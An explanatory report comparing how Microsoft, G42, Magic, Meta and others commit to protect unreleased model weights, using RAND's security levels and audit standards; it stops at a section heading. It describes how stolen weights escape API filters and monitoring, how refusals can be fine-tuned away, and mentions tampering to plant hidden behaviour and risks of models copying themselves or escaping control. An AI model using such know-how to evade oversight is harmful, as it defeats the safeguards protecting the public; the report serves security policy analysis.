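# How Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and other AI developers commit to protecting model weights

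## What a commitment to protect model weights contains

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Grok produces each word of an answer by running the user's text through billions of these numbers, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. The weights are stored as files, which for the most advanced models take up terabytes. Anyone who has a copy can run or alter the model without involving the company that made it.

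Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and other developers have promised in writing to guard their model weights against theft. Each makes the promise in a frontier safety framework, a published document in which it explains how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most advanced ("frontier") models, such as help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks. Most of the frameworks followed an agreement at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some set out security levels that rise as models become more dangerous, and others describe little more than ordinary company security.

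### Why a thief escapes the developer's safeguards

When people use a model through a company's website or API (the interface through which other software sends requests), the company has several ways to prevent harm. It has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and it can filter questions and answers, look for suspicious patterns of use, and close the account of someone who keeps asking about nerve agents.

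Few of these safeguards still work once the weights are stolen. The filters and monitoring run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy, and the thief has no account to ban. Refusals are trained into the weights, so the copy keeps them, but the thief can remove them with further training. This fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the computing power used for the original training. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, observes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the weights stay securely in the developer's possession. In a study of models that anyone may download, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, similarly noted that a model's use is harder to monitor when it runs locally than when people access it through an API.

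Stealing a model's weights also saves the thief the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To run a stolen model, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training method is worth something only to a group with the computers, data and engineers to use it, whereas a stolen weight file works at once.

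The developer also cannot take back weights that have leaked. It can fix a flaw in its own service, but the fix won't reach copies on other people's machines, and it cannot confirm that every copy is gone. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, based on press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A company can notice other kinds of misuse, react and do better next time, but almost all of the protection for weights has to work before a leak happens.

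### What the companies agreed to in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that four more had signed up by 7 February 2025: the chipmaker Nvidia, the coding-model company Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

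*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which an online archive lists as AGORA's, mentions weights in two places. In a list of current best practices, the signatories commit to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". This commitment is unconditional and applies whether or not a model is dangerous.

The other mention is in the part about thresholds. Each signatory commits to define the point at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, and to explain how it will keep its models below that point. The means listed include "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Here the security required depends on how dangerous the model is. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the signatories commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. In both places, the word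 "unreleased" excludes weights that a company has chosen to publish.

The signatories also promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish a framework showing how they meet these commitments. They may change their approach if they publicly explain why. They may also omit details that would increase risk if published, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, though they should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them.

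### Five parts of a commitment

"Robust security controls" can mean almost anything until a developer fills in the details. Five of them matter for comparing one framework with another:

- the trigger, which is whatever sets the requirement off: a test result, a risk rating, or nothing in particular because the requirement always applies;
- the attacker named, from a bored teenager to a foreign intelligence service;
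- the controls, meaning the actual measures, such as encryption or a cap on how many employees can reach the weights;
- the consequence if security falls short, for example a halt to training, a delayed release, or no stated consequence;
- the evidence offered to people outside the company that any of this happens.

The Seoul text covers some of these in more detail than others. It has a trigger of sorts, the threshold that each company sets for itself, and a drastic consequence. It contains almost nothing about the attacker beyond the word "insider", and it describes the controls only as "robust". For evidence, it calls for public transparency, but a company could stretch the exceptions above to cover most of what an outsider would want to know about its security. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief.

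To compare the frameworks, suppose a developer has trained but not released a model that, without safeguards, would materially help a person with undergraduate science training make and use a known biological weapon. Several frameworks set a threshold close to this model's capabilities. In the versions that METR quoted in December 2025, Microsoft's "high" rating covered a meaningful boost to someone with a science or engineering education who wants to build a known weapon, and Amazon's threshold covered expert-level instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy one. Any framework with a trigger should require some response to this model.

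The words "without safeguards" matter because a developer might test the example model with its refusals and filters on, find it harmless, and protect it accordingly, but a thief would switch them off. The relevant rating for theft is therefore the pre-mitigation rating, which describes what the model can do before the developer applies any safeguards.

The timing of stronger protection also matters. Weights exist from the first day of training and are usable some time before testing is complete. If a commitment requires stronger security only after a final test result, a dangerous model's weights will have only ordinary protection until then. Deciding not to release the model does not shorten that period, because the weights remain on the company's systems.

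### RAND's levels: security defined by who it stops

The usual terms for describing attackers come from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed some thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five classes of attacker by money, people, time and prior access. It compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and phishing to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each class. The report sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. It puts each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

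| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | One control added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on employees' own machines |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and much more access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
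| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

For the example model, the step from SL2 to SL3 probably matters most. A company that promised SL2 would be promising to keep out freelance hackers. SL3 assumes an attacker with a hundred times the budget, and the class it addresses includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, the attackers most likely to want a biological weapon. RAND also states that SL2 does not cover insiders, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

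The control in the SL4 row relies on the size of the weight files. Copying two terabytes out through a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take about 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

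These disputes affect how much a promise to meet a given level is worth. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The definitions are also hedged. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, and an SL5 system is one that somebody could plausibly claim can likely thwart its own class. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, is an attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

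The levels also don't specify which models need which level, a decision RAND left to companies and governments. They cover two of the five parts, the attackers and the controls, so a developer that adopts them still has to add the trigger, the consequence and the evidence.

### Control standards: security defined by practices

Developers still rely on control standards, which companies used to demonstrate good security long before 2024. A control standard is a list of practices against which an organisation can be assessed. Four standards come up often.

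SOC 2 Type II is a report by an independent accounting firm, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and controls, and the auditor tests, usually on samples, whether those controls worked throughout a period, typically three months to a year. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. Security is the only required topic, and the company decides whether to add others, such as confidentiality or availability.

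ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certifying body checks whether an organisation identifies its risks, chooses measures to deal with them, assigns responsibility for them, and reviews the results. The 2022 edition has an annex of 93 controls, and an organisation may leave out any of them if it can justify doing so. Certification confirms that the organisation has a working process, but the organisation itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

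The other two come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of controls for federal computer systems. An agency picks a low, moderate or high set according to how much damage a breach would do, and an assessor checks whether the chosen controls are in place and work as intended. SP 800-171 is a shorter set, derived largely from the moderate one, for contractors and others who hold sensitive but unclassified government information on their own systems. An assessment against it records whether the organisation meets each requirement.

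A company that fails any of the four has poor security, but passing them doesn't show which attackers it could stop. For example, two developers could have equally clean SOC 2 reports even if four hundred researchers can copy the weights at one, while at the other twenty people can query the weights through a narrow interface and nobody can copy them. If all access at both companies is authorised, logged and reviewed, both could pass the audit, but the second is much better protected against a disgruntled researcher. The organisation also generally decides what the assessment covers, so a certificate for its customer platform need not extend to the cluster where it trains its models.

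RAND lists measures equivalent to SP 800-171 at SL3, as one entry among several dozen. Its SL4 list includes FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, which builds on SP 800-53. RAND therefore treats compliance as only one of many measures needed to stop a crime syndicate or a state agency. NIST also publishes a supplement to SP 800-171, SP 800-172, for defending against persistent and well-resourced intruders, which suggests that the basic set is not enough against them.

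RAND also observed that general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements. This works when the organisation itself suffers the consequences of its mistakes, but less well when a theft would endanger everyone else, because two companies can follow the same guidance and reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough.

The control standards have one clear advantage over the levels because auditors check whether developers meet them. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and concedes that judging whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and even controversial. A claim to meet SL3 is therefore more useful but less well supported than a SOC 2 report, which is solid evidence but only partly shows whether the weights are protected. The most informative commitment would name the kind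 of attacker the developer intends to stop and let outsiders test the defenses by trying to break in.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes from sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They outlined how a government-enforced regime for AI would check compliance, through audits, in-person inspections, incident reports, break-in tests by independent government teams, and protection for whistleblowers. They rated self-regulation low on both security and likely compliance, and high only on its light burden for companies. Voluntary frameworks start with these weaknesses, which developers can reduce mainly by offering evidence that they comply.

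### How many frameworks cover weights

By December 2025, METR had found frameworks from twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All of the frameworks address the security of weights except the one from Naver, the South Korean internet company. In the versions that METR quoted, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie security requirements to a model's capabilities, and Google DeepMind uses levels modelled on RAND's.

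Eleven of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed include a commitment to protect model weights, so there is near-consensus that weights need protecting. But METR recorded only whether each framework has such a commitment. G42's four escalating levels count once, and so does Nvidia's single sentence about restricting access to essential personnel. The count doesn't show which attackers a framework is meant to stop, how strong its controls are, or whether anyone carried them out. METR cautions that some of the policies differ substantially. It also used the texts of late 2025, and several companies have since rewritten theirs.

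METR found that only nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, meaning stated levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks cover weight security without them, so their trigger for stronger protection is either looser or missing. Eight frameworks have conditions for halting development, but three of the eleven that cover weights (Amazon's, Cohere's and xAI's) had none. Amazon and xAI did have conditions for halting deployment, which would keep the public from using the example model while the developer went on training it and storing the weights.

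## Microsoft, G42 and Magic: security that rises with capability or follows RAND

Microsoft, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and Magic all promise stronger protection for weights as their models become more dangerous. Microsoft and G42 assign models to security tiers based on how dangerous they are. Magic promises a single increase in security, based on RAND's recommendations. Of the three, Microsoft has published the most about how it assigns models to tiers, and it revised its framework in February 2026.

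### How Microsoft rates a model

Under the version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in force since February 2026, Microsoft first screens models with a test it calls a leading indicator assessment. It screens every model that counts as a frontier model under applicable laws, such as the EU's AI Act and recent statutes in California and New York. It also screens any model, originally its own or another company's, that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

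Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), the first version, instead covered models that Microsoft's teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, plus any model whose initial training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The new rule gives Microsoft less discretion over which models to screen, but if legislators narrow their definitions, Microsoft's commitment will cover fewer models.

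The screening uses benchmarks (standard scored tests) of six abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomous planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. None of these abilities is about weapons, but Microsoft treats them as precursors to dangerous ones, because a model that has suddenly become much better at scientific reasoning may also have become better at explaining how to grow a pathogen. Microsoft picks benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 percent, presumably because a test on which every leading model scores nearly full marks wouldn't show a sudden improvement.

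Microsoft runs the screening during pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text), after pre-training, after post-training (the shorter stage that turns the raw model into a usable assistant) and before deployment. It repeats the screening at least every six months. The 2026 version added the test after post-training. Microsoft should therefore have screened the example model, which is fully trained but unreleased, three times. Testing during pre-training shortens the time that dangerous weights exist unchecked.

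A model that shows "frontier capabilities" moves on to a deeper assessment. In 2025 Microsoft defined the phrase as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or better-than-frontier results in most of them. Under that definition, a model that only matched its best competitors would not have received the deeper assessment, however much it knew about pathogens. The 2026 version keeps the phrase but drops the definition, so Microsoft may now test such a model but is not required to. The screening could also miss a model with ordinary general abilities and unusual skill in biology. Microsoft intends to move towards direct tests for dangerous capabilities as those tests mature.

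In the deeper assessment, testers look for the dangerous ability itself. They record their methods, their assumptions and any doubts about the tests' validity. They also try to draw out everything the model can do by fine-tuning it on the dangerous task, connecting it to tools or having several copies work together. Microsoft wants this effort to reflect the resources of the attackers it has in mind. This is the right way to test for the risk from theft, because a thief could do all of it with a stolen copy.

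The result is a pre-mitigation rating for each kind of danger that Microsoft tracks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the ratings work as follows:

| Rating | What the model does | Security that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't respond to questions about such weapons, or gives only public information | Baseline |
| Medium | Gives some help to a PhD-level expert who wants to develop a known weapon | Baseline |
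| High | Meaningfully helps such an expert with a new weapon, or a person with, for example, a science education with a known one | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| Critical | Meaningfully helps an expert with a highly dangerous new weapon, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person who wants a known one | The "highest level", with details still open |

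The example model's description matches the definition of the high rating almost word for word. The model would be rated critical only if it gave the same help to someone with little skill.

Two passages make it unclear what counts as a pre-mitigation rating. A model is rated low if it doesn't respond to questions about these weapons, although refusing is itself a safeguard. The deeper assessment may also consider "potential system-level mitigations", which could include filters on Microsoft's servers. If either safeguard lowered the example model's rating to medium, Microsoft would be protecting the weights as if that safeguard would also constrain someone who stole them. Fine-tuning the model during testing should reveal a dangerous ability behind the refusals. The filters are a more serious problem because the text expressly allows assessors to consider such mitigations. Assessors may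 also consider how much the model adds to what open-weight models already offer.

A high rating in any one category triggers the stronger security. For example, a model that could complete the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level without supervision would be rated high for "advanced autonomy", which would be sufficient. Microsoft added two categories in 2026: loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation. Microsoft is still researching how to test for these and has not set thresholds, so a model that posed only these risks would not yet trigger the stronger security.

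### What the ratings require

Microsoft gives every model it screens "robust baseline security protection", but doesn't describe the baseline further or say which attackers it should stop. This is the weakest part of the scheme for a model in training, because the framework guarantees only the baseline until the model has a rating.

At high, the measures must protect "against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Microsoft gives these examples:

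- strict control over who can reach the weights of its most capable models, with access only for core research and for the safety and security teams, and strong defences around the systems that hold them;
- several layers of protection throughout a model's life, so that one failure doesn't expose everything, and encryption of the weights;
- mock attacks by people who imitate realistic thieves and try to steal the weights, with outside testers "where appropriate".

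The mock attacks are the most informative of these because they test whether a thief would succeed. The access rule is loose because "core research" could mean twenty people or several hundred, a difference that some of RAND's experts considered decisive. Microsoft also calls all of these "examples of requirements", so it could substitute other measures.

Microsoft's framework is much less definite about critical models. They get "the highest level of security safeguards", but Microsoft admits that security practices need further work and investment before they can protect such models effectively. The requirements "will likely include" special work environments for developers, such as tamper-resistant workstations with detailed logging, and physical limits on how fast data can travel between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. Microsoft names no attacker at this level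 and does not promise to stop a state. It probably has foreign intelligence services in mind, because hardened workstations and throttled connections would be an expensive way to deter ordinary criminals.

The admission is reasonable, because RAND's experts disagree with one another and a claim to have solved the problem would be less believable. But Microsoft used the same words in February 2025, and it published no firmer list of requirements for critical models in the year between the two versions. The framework doesn't reflect any progress the company may have made internally.

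It is also unclear when the stronger measures must be in place. Microsoft writes that models rated high "will be subject to" them, which suggests that they apply as soon as a model is rated. But it also writes that high and critical models need further review and mitigations "prior to deployment", and its threshold tables list each rating's consequence under "deployment requirements". If the measures are required only before deployment, Microsoft could keep the example model unreleased for months with only baseline security for its weights. The first reading fits better with Microsoft's statement that security is "the first priority of this framework", but a commitment to protect against theft should specify when it takes effect.

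### The two references to RAND

Microsoft refers to RAND's work in two places. In the part on security measures, it lists RAND's report as an example of "existing best practice defined in leading standards and frameworks", along with NIST SP 800-53, SOC 2, guidance on deploying AI systems securely, and a NIST guide to secure software development. Microsoft promises to apply such practices "as relevant and appropriate". The 2025 version already included this reference.

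The other reference is new and appears in a later part on collaboration and learning. Microsoft says there that it uses "the RAND security level framework as a benchmark to guide robustness requirements" for unreleased model weights and critical infrastructure. The change log at the end of Microsoft's framework doesn't list this sentence separately, but it presumably falls under the entry for "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

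The new sentence ties Microsoft more closely to RAND than the old one did. In 2025, RAND's report was one item on a list of references that also included ordinary audit criteria. Microsoft now measures its requirements for unreleased weights against RAND's scale of attackers. But it doesn't name a level, so the benchmark for the example model could be SL2, SL3 or something higher.

Google DeepMind was more specific in the framework that METR quoted in March 2025, where it recommended particular RAND levels for particular capabilities. It said it was adopting RAND's security principles rather than the specific measures RAND lists. A company that adopts only the principle of SL3 promises to stop crime syndicates and insiders by whatever means it thinks sufficient, whereas adopting the measures would commit it to several dozen specific controls. Microsoft's "benchmark to guide" requirements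 could mean either, though the word "guide" suggests the looser sense.

Little else about security changed between the versions, and the text for high and critical models is nearly identical. Changes to testing affect weights indirectly. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now repeats it when a material change, such as significant further training, affects a deployed model's risk, though the lighter screening still takes place every six months. Microsoft also moved its regular review of the framework from every six months to every twelve and added a promise to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them.

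### How close Microsoft's high tier comes to SL3

Microsoft doesn't assign an SL number to any of its tiers, so any match with RAND's scale has to be inferred from the wording. Its high tier seems closest to SL3, which METR summarises as security intended to thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", because Microsoft describes that tier's attackers in almost the same words. SL2 leaves out insiders, and SL4 is aimed at state agencies, which Microsoft doesn't mention. The controls also suggest this match, since RAND introduces hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4 and Microsoft reserves them for its critical tier.

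The match is looser in other respects. Microsoft names neither the industrial spies nor the terrorist groups in RAND's SL3 class, and terrorists matter most for the example model. A defence that stops a capable crime syndicate would probably stop most terrorist groups too, because terrorists would use similar methods and often have less technical skill. But Microsoft's phrase "most cybercrime groups" could leave out the richest and most skilled gangs, which are the ones that separate SL3 from SL2. RAND also hedges its definitions, but it gives a rough size for the attack that each level should withstand. Microsoft doesn't, so outsiders can't judge whether a mock attack was strong enough to be a valid test.

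The published controls don't settle the question either. Microsoft limits which teams have access, but its examples don't include SL3's copy-resistant software or any other limit on what those people can do with their access. Encryption helps little against an insider whose job requires the decrypted weights. Microsoft may well have copy-resistant software, since it lists only examples and runs its own data centres. As published, the high tier targets roughly the same attackers as SL3, but the text gives too little detail to show that it would stop them.

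That is still a stricter target than Google DeepMind set for a similar danger. In the version of its framework that METR quoted in December 2025, Google DeepMind recommended security level 2 for models that help attackers with low to medium resources use weapons of this kind, and level 3 only for models that substantially accelerate AI research. If Microsoft's high tier does correspond to SL3, the example model would be protected one level higher at Microsoft than at Google DeepMind.

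### When Microsoft would pause

After Microsoft applies safety and security measures to a model rated high or critical, it tests the model again, aiming for a rating of low or medium. If it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause development and deployment until better methods exist. This commitment, worded the same in both versions, goes further than a promise to delay a release because Microsoft would also have to stop training the model.

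The pause is a flawed safeguard against theft because the second round of testing measures the model's capabilities. Training the example model to refuse questions about pathogens might bring its new rating down to low without making a stolen copy any less dangerous. The executives who approve a release receive a case that the model "has been adequately mitigated to low or medium risk level", and a good result on the capability tests could satisfy them even if the weights were poorly protected. The pause could apply to theft, since Microsoft might be unable to mitigate that risk, but Microsoft doesn't say that failing to reach the security required at the high risk level would trigger it. Microsoft could easily add an explicit rule, such as stopping training if a mock thief gets the weights out and the company can't fix the weakness within a set number of days.

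A pause also leaves the existing weights as easy to steal as before. Moving them to an isolated system or deleting some copies would reduce the risk, but the framework requires neither.

The pause applies most clearly to critical models. Microsoft concedes that security practices aren't yet mature enough to protect them effectively, which implies that it should halt development if a model is rated critical before those practices mature. Microsoft doesn't draw this conclusion itself, and it could argue that the measures available at the time were sufficient. Its executives would make that judgment, subject to internal audit and board oversight.

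*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, found this kind of problem throughout. Vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do, to judge whether the planned response was adequate, or to determine afterwards whether the company had kept its word. A company that combined the leading practices already in use among the twelve would score 54 percent, three times the current median. These scores cover whole frameworks, not weight security alone. Microsoft's commitment to pause has the same problem because it depends largely on the word "sufficiently", which Microsoft interprets for itself.

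### G42's four security levels

G42 (2025) published its framework on 6 February 2025 and set up a governance board to oversee it. According to G42, it developed the framework with METR and the nonprofit SaferAI. The framework has two parallel scales, one for the safeguards on a released model and one for the protection of weights and other sensitive data. METR quotes the definitions of the four security levels, and G42's own summary gives the controls for each:

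| Level | Models it covers | Attackers it should stop | Controls in G42's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with minimal hazardous capabilities | None named | No special measures; open release possible |
| 2 | Those with capabilities that require controlled access | Malicious individuals or organisations, including state-sponsored groups, organised crime and terrorists | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
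| 3 | Those approaching capabilities that could help state programmes | Concerted attempts with state support, against weights or key algorithmic secrets | Encryption, access that involves several parties, zero-trust architecture |
| 4 | Those that call for maximum safeguards | Concerted attempts with state support, against weights | "Maximum security measures" |

(In a zero-trust architecture, the system checks every request for access, including requests from inside the company's own network.)

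G42 numbers its security levels like RAND's, but it promises far more at level 2 than RAND's SL2 requires. SL2 is meant to stop freelance hackers, while G42's level 2 should make it "highly unlikely" that even a state-sponsored organisation could obtain the weights. If that organisation were a leading state agency, this goal would belong at SL4 or above on RAND's scale.

The access controls and simulated attacks that G42's summary lists at level 2 are sensible, but they are a weak defence against a state-sponsored group. The summary may leave out other level 2 measures, but the gap between goal and controls is wide enough that G42's goal of stopping such groups probably overstates the protection. Microsoft's measures for its high tier are more convincing, although the tier's stated goal is only to stop criminals and insiders. Its examples include encryption, which G42's summary mentions only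 at level 3.

The goals of levels 3 and 4, by contrast, hardly differ. Both levels should withstand concerted attempts to steal the weights with support from state programmes. Level 3 is slightly broader because it also covers "key algorithmic secrets", the methods a developer used to build the model. Only the word "maximum", which G42 uses for both the safeguards and the controls at level 4, indicates that level 4 is stricter. A security team couldn't tell from these definitions what to add when a model moves from level 3 to level 4.

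G42 ties its security levels to capability thresholds and moves to a higher level when a model reaches one. A model reaches the biological threshold if it enables "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new and far more damaging ones. A second threshold covers automating powerful cyberattacks, and G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions.

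The example model probably meets G42's biological threshold, though it fits Microsoft's more closely. Someone with an undergraduate degree in physics or chemistry may have studied only introductory biology, and the model would help that person. G42 could object that its threshold describes a complete beginner, while the example model needs a user with more training. If the threshold applies, level 2 fits best, because level 3 is for models that could strengthen a state's programme and the example model mainly helps individuals. G42 would then have to protect the weights from criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups, using controls such as limited access and practice attacks.

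G42 has committed to stop if the safeguards fall short. METR counts G42's framework among those with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

G42 planned to introduce its framework in stages. The first six months were for governance structures, basic security protocols and capability definitions, and the next six were for red-teaming and expanding operational safeguards. Red-teaming is one of G42's level 2 controls, so a model that needed level 2 in the spring of 2025 might have arrived before red-teaming was in full use. If the schedule began when the framework was published, the final stage, continuous improvement, started in February 2026.

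In May 2026, G42's download page still offered its framework and mentioned no later edition. Microsoft, by contrast, rewrote its framework's scope and testing schedule within a year, partly in response to new laws.

### Magic's conditional promise

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) has no security tiers. In the text METR quotes, Magic promises security measures "based on recommendations in RAND's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights* report", because its other safeguards depend on keeping the models in its possession.

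Magic describes two measures. The first is to protect weights and code so well that theft becomes "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The second is internal compartmentalisation, which uses strong access controls and authentication to limit who can enter the training environment or reach the code and weights.

Magic takes its measures from RAND but doesn't commit to SL3 or any other level on RAND's scale. Its two measures are broad enough to describe most of RAND's list without committing Magic to any particular item. The attackers it names give a better idea of what it intends. "Non-state actors" include everyone from amateurs to crime syndicates, so a defence that makes theft extremely difficult for all of them would be close to SL3. Defending against "state-level actors" would require SL4 or SL5, but Magic plans to do this only "eventually", without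 giving a date or condition. Magic covers insiders, whom Microsoft names, only indirectly, by limiting internal access.

The trigger is also open to interpretation. Magic will introduce the measures "if and when we observe evidence that our models are proficient" in one of several areas: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that can copy and sustain themselves, and, "potentially," help with biological weapons. Magic calls its capability levels for these areas illustrative. It commits to developing detailed tests for them before it deploys frontier coding models, and METR observes that its policy relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. But a dangerous model would not trigger the security measures until Magic had looked for the danger and found it. Microsoft at least applies a baseline to every model it screens, without waiting for such evidence.

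Whether Magic would have to introduce the RAND-based measures for the example model depends on how it reads its own biological threshold. The threshold begins broadly, with "expert-level guidance" that makes biological weapons more accessible or more severe, and the model would meet that description. The illustration that follows is narrower, describing a model with which a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent or an expert could make a new biological threat. The example model helps with a known weapon, and many known weapons can't cause a pandemic. Anthrax, for instance, hardly spreads between people. If Magic treated the illustration as the test, the model could fall short even though it would help someone kill a large number of people. Microsoft would rate the same model high and have to secure it accordingly, whether or not the weapon was contagious.

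In its December 2025 count, METR lists Magic's policy among those with conditions for halting development, but not among those with conditions for halting deployment. The reverse is true of Amazon and xAI.

The status of Magic's policy is less certain than that of Microsoft's framework. The latest firm evidence that Magic still stands behind it is from December 2025, when METR included it among twelve existing policies. The description of the four areas of concern was the same then as in METR's March 2025 survey, so Magic had apparently not revised that part between the two dates.

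## Meta and Nvidia: tighter access to weights once a model is rated dangerous

Meta and Nvidia also tie the protection of weights to what a model can do, but they describe that protection mainly as limiting who inside the company may access them. Neither company specifies which attackers it wants to stop or commits to one of RAND's security levels. Meta restricts access according to a three-tier risk rating, which it rewrote in April 2026. Nvidia covers access to weights in a single sentence.

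### How Meta rates a model

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the second version of a document first published in February 2025. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* shows that the company was still assessing models under the framework in July 2026.

Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each one, it identifies "threat scenarios", the chains of events that could lead to it, and assesses how much a model would help someone carry one out. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the model as it is before any safeguards. Testers typically work with a version that has had no safety training, and they may fine-tune it until it never refuses. Meta is clearer on this point than Microsoft, which can give its lowest rating to a model that merely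 declines to answer.

The first version, which Meta (2025) called its *Frontier AI Framework*, had the same three tiers with different contents:

| Tier | Version | Which models | Protection of weights | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2025 | Those that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, if Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Access only for "a small number of experts"; protection against hacking and exfiltration as far as feasible and commercially practicable | "Stop development" |
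| Critical | 2026 | Those whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or whose deployment could uniquely enable one in a way Meta can't mitigate | Heightened access controls under the two executives, as far as feasible and commercially practicable | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High | 2025 | Those that give "significant uplift" towards a scenario without enabling it | Access only for "a core research team"; protection against hacking and exfiltration | "Do not release" |
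| High | 2026 | Those whose deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Heightened access controls and security protections | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate | 2025 | Those that give no significant uplift | Depends on the release strategy | "Release" |
| Moderate or lower | 2026 | Those that could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Depends on the deployment strategy | "Deploy" |

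The moderate tier sets no specific security requirements because Meta releases the weights of some of its models, and a company has no reason to restrict access to weights it is about to publish. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the first version, called open-sourcing AI essential to American leadership. The tier also sets no specific requirements for moderate models that Meta does not release.

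For the two upper tiers, the 2025 version described who would keep access as "a core research team" and "a small number of experts". These descriptions are loose, but an auditor could have checked the list of people with access against them. The rewrite's "heightened access controls" could allow access to ten people or a thousand, as long as the controls are tighter than before. The rewrite did add tampering to the things the controls must prevent. Someone who alters weights could, for instance, plant hidden behaviour in a model without copying it. The rewrite also named the two responsible executives, where the 2025 version had only "a leadership team".

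Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). That is fair for much of the document, but the passage on securing weights became less specific. Elsewhere, Meta added loss of control as a category of risk, promised a public report with each frontier release, and brought more models into scope. In 2025 it defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced in existence. It now also includes any model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's own earlier ones, or that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A lightly modified version of a dangerous model inherits the original's rating and needs at least equivalent safeguards.

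### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

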